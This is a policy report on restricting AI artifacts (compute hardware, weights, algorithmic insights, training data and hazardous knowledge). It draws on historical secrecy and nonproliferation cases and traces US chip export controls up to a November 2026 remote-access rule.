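# Which AI Artifacts Can Be Restricted: Hardware, Weights, Algorithms, Data and Hazardous Knowledge

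## The five kinds of AI artifact and what it means to restrict them

Governments and companies that want to keep a dangerous AI capability from someone have to restrict something more specific than AI as a whole. They can restrict five kinds of artifact: compute hardware, trained weights, algorithmic insights, training data, and hazardous knowledge that models can output. "Artifact" is used broadly here, since an insight is not an object in the ordinary sense.

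Restricting one kind of artifact can leave the others unrestricted. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). That rule did not restrict published research papers or models that anyone could download.

The easiest way to see where each artifact comes in is to follow one model from start to finish. Most developers disclose too little for that, but in *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six language models together with their training data, code and logs. The example here is the largest of the six.

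### From chips to a weights file

**Compute hardware** means the specialised chips used for AI and the equipment that joins them into one system. The K2 Team, for example, trained on servers that each hold eight Nvidia H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), with fast network links between the servers. Many developers rent this hardware. Outside China, three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market, according to Sastry and colleagues.

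**Training data** is the text, images or other material from which a model learns. The K2 Team's published collection comes to 21.6 terabytes of web pages, worked mathematics, computer code and examples of planning. The team used software to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its text, rather than collecting all of it from human writers.

In pre-training, the main stage, the model repeatedly predicts each next token in a stretch of text. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 of these adjustments, each based on about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion. It then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training took about two more weeks. The team trained five separate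 versions of the model, each for one type of work such as search or scientific reasoning, by rewarding success. It then merged the five into one model and finally trained that model on worked examples.

The usual measure of how much computing a run took is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. (The same letters with "per second" attached give the speed of a chip, a standing source of confusion.) *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a different model, uses a common approximation:

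training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A parameter is one of the model's internal numbers. K2-Horizon has 379 billion of them but uses only about 25 billion for any one token, because a routing step sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Six times 25 billion times 17 trillion gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true total is higher, since this estimate leaves out post-training and the stretches of training that the team discarded after sudden jumps in error.

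The Beam developers ran Nvidia's B300 chips at 21 per cent of their theoretical peak speed during pre-training. At that rate, a single B300 would need roughly 170 years for K2-Horizon's run, and a thousand would need about nine weeks.

An **algorithmic insight** is an idea about how to build or train a model that gives more capability for the same hardware or data. Two teams with the same chips and text can produce models of very different quality because one knows more about training. The K2 Team, for example, changed a step at which the standard design puts every token through the same calculation. In the team's version, a router chooses 4 out of 64 alternative calculations for each token. Together with the older routing idea described earlier, this let a 36-billion-parameter model come close to the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, while using about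 a seventh as many parameters per token.

Training produces a file of **weights**, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. K2-Horizon's file holds 379 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 758 gigabytes. Once the file exists, the training chips are free for other work, and the model can run without the training data.

### From weights to answers

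Running a model is called inference. Someone loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips and feeds in a request, and the program computes an answer token by token. K2-Horizon's weights fit into a single server of the kind that trained it, which has eight H200 chips with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The team also published a version that stores most of the numbers less precisely. It takes up under a third of the space and scores 0.74 points lower on the average of three benchmarks. So one copy of a model runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it. Serving the public takes far more hardware because there are so many users, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference accounts for the majority of all AI computing.

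Much depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a **hosted model** keeps them, and users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an **open-weight model**, such as K2-Horizon or the 1.6-trillion-parameter Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include things like the code and training data, on terms that let anyone use and modify them, but notes that people still disagree about exactly what a release must include.

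The same model can be both sold as a service and released for download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot also charges for access to K3 on its own service, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the prices. A customer can therefore pay Moonshot for answers, or download the weights and find the considerable hardware needed to run them.

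Someone who has a model's weights can also change them. **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) used only eight GPUs to further train published Qwen and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models need more hardware, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of DeepSeek-V4 on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. **Distillation** trains one model on the answers of another and does not require the other model's weights.

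The last kind of artifact is **hazardous knowledge**, which is information that a user can get from a model and that would help someone do serious harm. Very few of a model's answers contain it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. The same information may also be in the training data or in a library, but it counts as a separate artifact because the user can get it by asking the model, without needing the data or the weights.

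### Objects, files and ideas

Sastry and colleagues divide these artifacts into two groups. Hardware is physical, so only one party can have a given chip at a time. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, and any number of people can have them at once. This division is correct, but the intangible group combines files, such as weights and datasets, with insights and hazardous knowledge, which are ideas and rather different from files.

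| Artifact | Kind | How another party comes to have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute hardware | Object | Buys, rents, smuggles or manufactures it |
| Weights | File | Copies the file, or trains a comparable model |
| Training data | File | Copies it, or collects similar material again |
| Algorithmic insights | Idea | Reads it, hears it from someone, or finds it again |
| Hazardous knowledge | Idea | Asks a model, reads it elsewhere, or works it out |

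A copy of a weights file is exact and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the copying. Routine work also produces many copies. During K2-Horizon's training, the software saved the state of the model about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job sent completed saves to Amazon's storage service. However, somebody has to reach the file to copy it, because nobody can memorise 379 billion numbers or pass them on in conversation. A rival without access will not arrive at the same numbers independently either. The rival can train a model of similar ability, but only by repeating the spending on chips and the months of training.

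People can use an idea without such access. The routing trick above can be stated in one sentence, and a competent engineer could start from that. The K2 Team's own choices show how easily ideas spread between developers. It took the dimensions of three of its smaller models from Alibaba's published Qwen3 designs. For its largest model, it started with a batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) close to the one DeepSeek had published for an earlier model, then halved the batch size after some small tests.

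Separate groups also discover the same ideas. In small experiments, the team found that the best size for each adjustment falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, which is consistent with earlier published work. The team would presumably have found the same pattern even if nobody had published anything on the subject.

The distinction between files and ideas is not perfectly sharp. Program code, for example, is a file that contains an idea. A team that cannot copy the code may still be able to write its own version if it understands what the code does.

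### Denial, delay and controlled access

**Denial** means that the restricted party does not get the capability while the restriction lasts. **Delay** means that the party gets the capability later than it otherwise would. If a firm would have had a capability in 2027 but gets it in 2029 because of a restriction, the delay is two years. Nobody can observe the 2027 date, so every figure for a delay depends on a guess about what would have happened without the restriction.

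Both definitions concern the capability rather than the artifact, a distinction that is easy to miss. Sastry and colleagues say the purpose of chip export controls is to slow an adversary's technological advance by denying it the most advanced computing hardware. The exporter denies the artifact in order to delay the capability. It could withhold every chip and still delay nothing if the adversary had good enough chips of its own.

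A restriction may be meant only to delay. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which argues that governments should build the means to halt dangerous AI development, gives time to prepare as one reason for a halt. The value of a year's delay then depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare.

Under **controlled access**, approved users may use the artifact under supervision but may not take a copy. Barnett and colleagues include this among their measures as "structured access" for a limited set of users. Ordinary commercial hosting also keeps the weights from customers, but the host need not vet them beyond checking payment. For hardware, controlled access means that a cloud company rents out computing time and checks who the client is. Controlled access makes little sense for an idea, because anyone who has understood it already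 has a copy.

Which of these results a restriction achieves has historically depended on whom it was aimed at and on conditions such as a physical bottleneck in production or a small number of holders.

### Individuals, firms and states

An individual can download files, query hosted models and run small models at home. The smallest K2-Horizon model, for example, takes up 2.2 gigabytes, and its makers intend it for phones. Training a leading model is far beyond an individual's means. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

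A large firm has that kind of money and can hire people who know the methods, but it still has to buy or rent its chips from a handful of suppliers and obey the law wherever it has offices and customers. A state can fund a domestic chip industry for as long as it likes and use spies, and other countries' courts have little power over it. These categories overlap, because a firm backed by its government may have some of the state's options.

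Suppose a restriction aims to keep a party from training language models on modern AI chips at all, and the chip sellers and cloud companies comply. This works against a lone individual, who cannot build a chip factory and will be no better able to build one in five years.

China is a different case. The American rules of October 2022 restricted both advanced chips and the machines that make them. Yet by 2023 a Chinese manufacturer had produced a fairly advanced processor for Huawei's phones, using what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process. *Piccolo* (2026) reports 647 training attempts on a 27-billion-parameter model, which took about 6,300 chip-hours in all on Alibaba's own Zhenwu 810E accelerators. The restriction has failed to meet that very strict aim.

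*Piccolo* cannot settle whether the chip controls delayed China. The whole campaign used at most 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 1/900 of K2-Horizon's run, which leaves open how well such chips would handle a much larger job. Observers also disagree about what would have happened without the controls. Sastry and colleagues cite some who worry that the controls sped up China's drive to make its own chips, and others who answer that the drive began long before 2022. A claim that chip controls "work" therefore can't be checked unless it names the party and the years, since an observer in November 2022 and one in late 2026 could give opposite answers about China and both be right.

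## Eight conditions under which past restrictions held

The eight conditions below helped determine whether past restrictions held. They come from five cases: the withholding of physics papers on nuclear fission in 1939–40, the control of the material needed to make nuclear bombs, a 1979 court fight over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, American export controls on encryption, and a dispute in 2011–12 over bird flu research. Each condition has a test question, and a yes suggests that a restriction is more likely to hold.

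| Condition | Test question |
| --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Does using it depend on a scarce physical thing? |
| Few holders | Do only a few people or firms have it? |
| Slow copying | Are copies costly to make, or can someone recall them? |
| Slow rediscovery | Would outsiders take a long time to find it themselves? |
| Separability | Can one cut off the dangerous part and leave what commerce wants? |
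| Visible evasion | Can whoever imposes the restriction see people evading it? |
| Consent of holders | Do the people under the restriction accept it? |
| Legal authority | May the state lawfully impose it? |

A holder is someone who already has the artifact and must withhold it. For example, when fission papers were withheld from Nazi Germany, only the physicists who had written them were asked to consent. "Long" means long compared with the time the restriction has to last.

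### Fission papers, 1939–40

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the reaction would sustain itself, and someone might use it to make a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the relevant measurements from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

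Fermi reluctantly agreed in March to hold back Columbia's papers, and Szilard's friends won over leading British physicists and several American ones. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. On 7 April it submitted for publication an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and the government then began to support nuclear research.

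There were few holders, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were then running this kind of experiment. But rediscovery was quick, as the two groups had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and Joliot did not consent. He believed in open science, and he needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the Americans had joined the pact.

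Much the same restriction held a year later. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held the rest, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. The government had declined to do this itself, and in April an admiral had suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. By that June, the German army was completing its defeat of France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

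The most valuable secret was probably Fermi and a student's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. It absorbs so few that a reactor could use carbon to slow its neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper but agreed not to publish. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and that may be right. But rediscovery was slow by luck, because American secrecy did not cause the German error and nobody in New York could have predicted it.

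The restriction was also hard to hide from readers. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped mentioning fission, drew the correct conclusion, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942 (the Nuclear Museum's date for the letter). In any case, too much had appeared before 1940. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already concluded from research papers, most of them foreign, that a chain reaction was possible.

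### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In a textbook chapter that appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern describe getting this material as the hardest step in making a bomb. According to the CERN Courier, some scientists on the wartime bomb project, including Szilard, told policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many countries could build one if they had the material.

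They were right about the ideas. A 1946 American law put nearly all information about atomic weapons under government control, but Soviet spies had already obtained much of it during the war, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Rosenthal and Stern add that the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the greatest secret, that such a weapon was possible.

Controls on nuclear material did better. Exporters supply it only to countries that accept international inspection, and most countries have agreed by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, in return for help with nuclear power. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, counts only ten countries that have ever had them, out of dozens that could.

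Fissile material meets most of the conditions. Nobody can duplicate a kilogram of plutonium, a state that starts from nothing needs years to make its own, and inspectors can weigh what they find. It falls short mainly on separability, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs. Vermeer thinks that an American programme to spread peaceful nuclear technology probably sped up proliferation. Evasion is also not always visible, as Syria showed by building a reactor in secret, which Israel bombed in 2007 before it was finished.

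However, the controls are not the only reason the count is ten. Germany and Japan, for example, have had less reason to want a bomb because the United States has protected them.

### The *Progressive* case, 1979

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had never had access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from published sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a local newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that covered much of the same ground. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

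The state had legal authority, at least for six months, though no higher court ruled on it. Separability was not a problem, because hydrogen bomb designs have no commercial use. Evasion was easy to detect, because it consisted of printing the material in a newspaper. These conditions did little to help once amateurs could work out the idea and were determined to publish it.

The government lost control of information about the hydrogen bomb, but building one stayed out of reach for nearly everyone because it needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb requires fissile material.

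### Encryption from the 1970s to 2000

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. American academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented it in the 1970s. This alarmed the National Security Agency because it would make foreign messages harder to intercept. According to Vermeer, the agency tried to get the foundation to stop funding such work, but failed. It then warned the organisers of a conference that they would be breaking arms-export rules. The warning led to bad press and hearings in Congress.

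In 1979 the agency tried talking to universities instead, and they agreed to a limited security review of research. This worked for a while, but over the next two decades banks, hospitals and online shops came to need the same strong encryption that the agency wanted to keep from foreigners. American firms could not export it without a special exemption. Consent to the restrictions declined as the commercial interest grew. There was no physical bottleneck, because encryption software ran on ordinary computers and copies cost nothing. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program for free, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government dropped most of the controls by 2000, after court defeats and a critical report from the National Academies.

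Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although motivated users, presumably the ones the agency worried about most, got it anyway. The policy also harmed ordinary users, including Americans, because it slowed the adoption of good encryption in the United States. It led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" options into common standards, which caused security problems for decades. In 2023, researchers were still finding flaws connected with the practice in a radio system for emergency services.

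Rediscovery had been quick too. Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept this secret until 1997, by which time the academics' version was protecting credit card payments.

### Bird flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In December an American advisory board, which had no power to enforce its recommendations, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board changed its mind in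 March after seeing revised papers, and both had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish, and it granted him one.

Few people had the details, but two groups had reached similar results by different methods, which suggests that a third could have done the same fairly quickly. The experiments require a secure laboratory and real skill, so most governments could do them but most individuals could not. Separability caused the most trouble, because health officials wanted the list of dangerous mutations to check wild birds for them, and nobody found a workable way to give the list only to those officials. The researchers were also more willing to pause their experiments than to cut their papers.

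### How the cases score

The fission papers have two columns because the same restriction failed in 1939 and held in 1940. The 1940 score for rediscovery refers to the carbon measurement.

| Condition | Fission papers, 1939 | Fission papers, 1940 | Fissile material | *Progressive* article | Encryption, 1990s | Bird flu papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
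| Few holders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Slow copying | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slow rediscovery | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separability | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Visible evasion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Consent of holders | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Legal authority | Not used | Not used | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
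| Result | Failed within weeks | Held in the US during the war | Denied many states, delayed others | Delayed about six months | Slowed ordinary users | Delayed some months |

Nine of the 48 answers are "partly", although the questions are meant to have yes-or-no answers. In most of these cases, the answer differed between parties or changed during the dispute. Someone else could reasonably score several cells differently.

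### Other lists of conditions

Several researchers have drawn up similar lists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examine attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. They consider how much states want a ban, which depends on a weapon's military value and its horribleness, and how feasible the ban is. Feasibility depends on a clear rule, the ability to comply with it, the ability to verify that others comply, and the number of countries that have to agree. Their verification condition is close to this report's condition of visible evasion, and a small number of countries is close to its condition of few holders.

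None of the eight conditions exactly matches the need for a clear rule. In the Second World War, armies could keep to "no gas" but not to "no bombing of cities", partly because a bomber crew can miss its target. German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint collapsed. Separability covers some of this, since it concerns whether anyone can draw a line at all, but a line can exist and still be too complicated to keep.

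CNAS also finds that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. States broke binding treaties on poison gas, and they have kept informal agreements on exports. The apparent conflict with the condition of legal authority is mostly explained by whom the rule binds. A court can stop a Wisconsin magazine for six months but has little power over a government at war. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states are restrained mainly by the fear that a rival will answer in kind. Legal authority therefore deserves some weight for restrictions on individuals and firms, and very little for restrictions on foreign states.

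Their emphasis on military value exposes a gap in the eight questions, none of which covers how badly someone wants the restricted item. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 even though the restriction on nuclear weapons meets nearly every condition.

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks whether each is risky, has both civilian and military uses, has high barriers to entry, and depends on physical assets that someone can control. Like the eight conditions, his account emphasizes physical assets and agreement among the people affected. The internet is a less useful comparison here because the American government largely chose not to restrict it.

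Genetic engineering is a better test. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for resuming them. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the halt. Soviet delegates joined the consensus at Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was then building up a secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The case supports consent as a condition among scientists who work openly, but it also shows that consent may not be enough where nobody can detect evasion.

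In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas collects technologies that someone delayed or gave up, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, and argues that people underestimate how often this happens. Some examples are doubtful. He says electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but bad batteries are a simpler explanation. More importantly, most of his cases involve a government or firm that held itself back, which is different from keeping a technology from someone who wants it. Maas describes his ratings of how well the cases transfer to advanced AI as subjective.

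### What five cases can show

Eight yes-or-no conditions allow 256 combinations, and the table covers only six, too few for any statistical method to separate the conditions' effects. The conditions also tend to occur together. A physical bottleneck usually means that there are few holders, copying is slow and evasion can be detected, so we cannot tell from the success in restricting fissile material which of these conditions mattered.

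Comparing the fission papers of 1939 with those of 1940 avoids part of the problem, because the field, the country and many of the people were the same. But it doesn't establish that consent made the difference, because two other conditions also changed and war had begun. The carbon measurement proved harder to repeat than the neutron experiments, and no French team was trying to found an industry on the papers that Breit's committee withheld.

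The known cases are biased in two directions. Secrets that hold leave little for historians to find, which makes secrecy look weaker than it is. The GCHQ work would not be in the record if the agency had not disclosed it. Undiscovered evasion makes restrictions look stronger than they are. Until 1992, for example, one could have counted the ban on biological weapons as a success in the Soviet Union. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

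Hindsight affects the scoring too. The carbon measurement gets a yes for slow rediscovery only because the German result is now known. Someone filling in the table in May 1940 would have had to guess.

The more basic objection is that any analogy picks out some similarities and ignores others. A study of early nuclear diplomacy in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection warns that states funded and controlled nuclear technology, whereas private firms lead AI development. People also draw different lessons from the same history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign, found its success limited or ambiguous at best, but thought the campaign had probably helped bring about the later censorship. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the wartime leaks that even a project with the security of Los Alamos would keep only a short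 lead.

Comparing one condition at a time is safer than comparing whole technologies. It is useful to ask whether a particular artifact depends on something scarce, but not whether AI as a whole resembles nuclear weapons. A single historical case can also refute a sweeping claim. Breit's committee refutes the claim that scientists never keep voluntary secrets, and the *Progressive* case refutes the claim that a court order is enough. The cases don't show how likely a new restriction is to hold.

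### Whether any condition is necessary or sufficient

None of the eight conditions is sufficient alone. Fissile material is scarce, but North Korea still obtained some. The law supported the government's case against *The Progressive*, yet the magazine eventually published its article on the hydrogen bomb. Few people held the bird flu research, but journals still published the papers.

Legal authority is not necessary either, since Breit's committee had none. Consent is not necessary if others can find and destroy what is being restricted, as when inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 war whether or not Iraq agreed. A physical bottleneck is not necessary for delay, since export controls slowed the spread of encryption without one. It may be necessary for denial that lasts decades, but this is a conjecture because the only such denial among the five cases met nearly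 all the conditions.

When people can use an idea without scarce equipment, slow rediscovery is logically necessary for any long delay, however loyally the idea's holders keep the secret. Anyone who wants a capability needs both the knowledge and the means to use it. Withholding the means requires a physical bottleneck and someone to police it. Without a bottleneck, a restriction can only withhold the knowledge, which works until someone leaks it or discovers it independently. GCHQ kept one of its methods secret from 1973 until 1997, with a strict secrecy law and a small number of holders who consented. Three American academics found the same method in 1977, so Britain's lead lasted about four years.

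## Compute hardware

Chips are the only one of the five kinds of AI artifact that must be manufactured, so they are the most likely to have a physical bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues argue that AI chips are easier to govern than any other input to a model because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and come from a concentrated supply chain.

### Four properties of AI chips

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they take up a lot of space and power. A server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that most comparisons use, draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and fills a building that satellites can usually see. Chips are excludable because whoever has one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and measure how fast they run.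 The supply chain is concentrated because only one or two companies can carry out some of the steps.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, while trained models get one "high" and data and algorithms get none. The ranking seems right, but detectability, excludability and quantifiability all weaken once the chips leave the factory. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whose model is running inside, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip's owner can exclude other users, but a government on another continent can do so only if the owner cooperates. Anyone can measure a chip, but nobody has managed to count the ones in China. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country by the end of 2025 despite the American controls, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier*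 (2026).

The supply chain matters most, because a restriction needs only one step that the restricted party can't repeat.

Design is the easiest step in making chips for others to repeat. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Huawei and Alibaba now design their own AI chips. A finished design is also a file, so it is as hard to restrict as any other file.

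Manufacturing is much harder. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC still makes Nvidia's H200, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines can do some of the same work, and produced the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's 2023 phone. Sastry and colleagues cite an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

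An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have made nearly all of it. The Chinese company CXMT may become a serious rival. It is aiming for 30 per cent of the DRAM market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

The bottleneck is in chipmaking machines and factories more than in chip design. It is mostly outside the United States, so American rules have to apply abroad.

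### How the American controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It keeps a list of items that nobody may export to certain places without a licence. It reviews some licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses them, and decides others case by case. Its foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including chips made by TSMC in Taiwan.

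BIS decides which chips to control partly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chipmaking machines, advanced chips and computers that contain them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS banned those too and began to require a licence for chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Foundries now also needed a licence to supply two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, according to Sandler,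 Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and on foreign-made products. Controls on high-bandwidth memory began at about the same time, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test finished chips.

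The AI Diffusion Rule, also issued in January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* described a draft with three tiers of countries. Close allies faced few limits, and China and Russia stayed blocked. Each country in between had a cap, equivalent in the draft to about 32,000 H100s for 2025. The rule also covered the weights of some models. In May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.

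The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. These included the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited exports of a chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers and required an American laboratory to test samples before export, among other conditions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed banned.

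### The remote-access rule of November 2026

None of these rules clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

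The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre will give restricted companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

The limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s at 15,832 each, or 95 servers of eight. According to a National Law Review calculation, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed it. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

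Even so, 760 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete the pre-training of K2-Horizon in about 100 days. At the 21 per cent that the Beam developers achieved on different chips, it would take a little over six months. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing to train a model of that size without anyone needing a licence. It could not compete with the largest American developers this way. Transformer reported in early 2025 that they were thought to be training on clusters of about 100,000 H100s.

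Splitting one large job between several sites does not avoid the limit, because BIS counts data centres as one if they pool their work over a network (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). But a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators for separate jobs would apparently stay below the limit.

The rule also requires chip sellers to obtain a data centre customer's screening of its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers a client in an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

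Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence, regardless of who the data centre's clients are, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved entities. The rule gives foundries fewer ways to treat a Chinese-designed chip as uncontrolled. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

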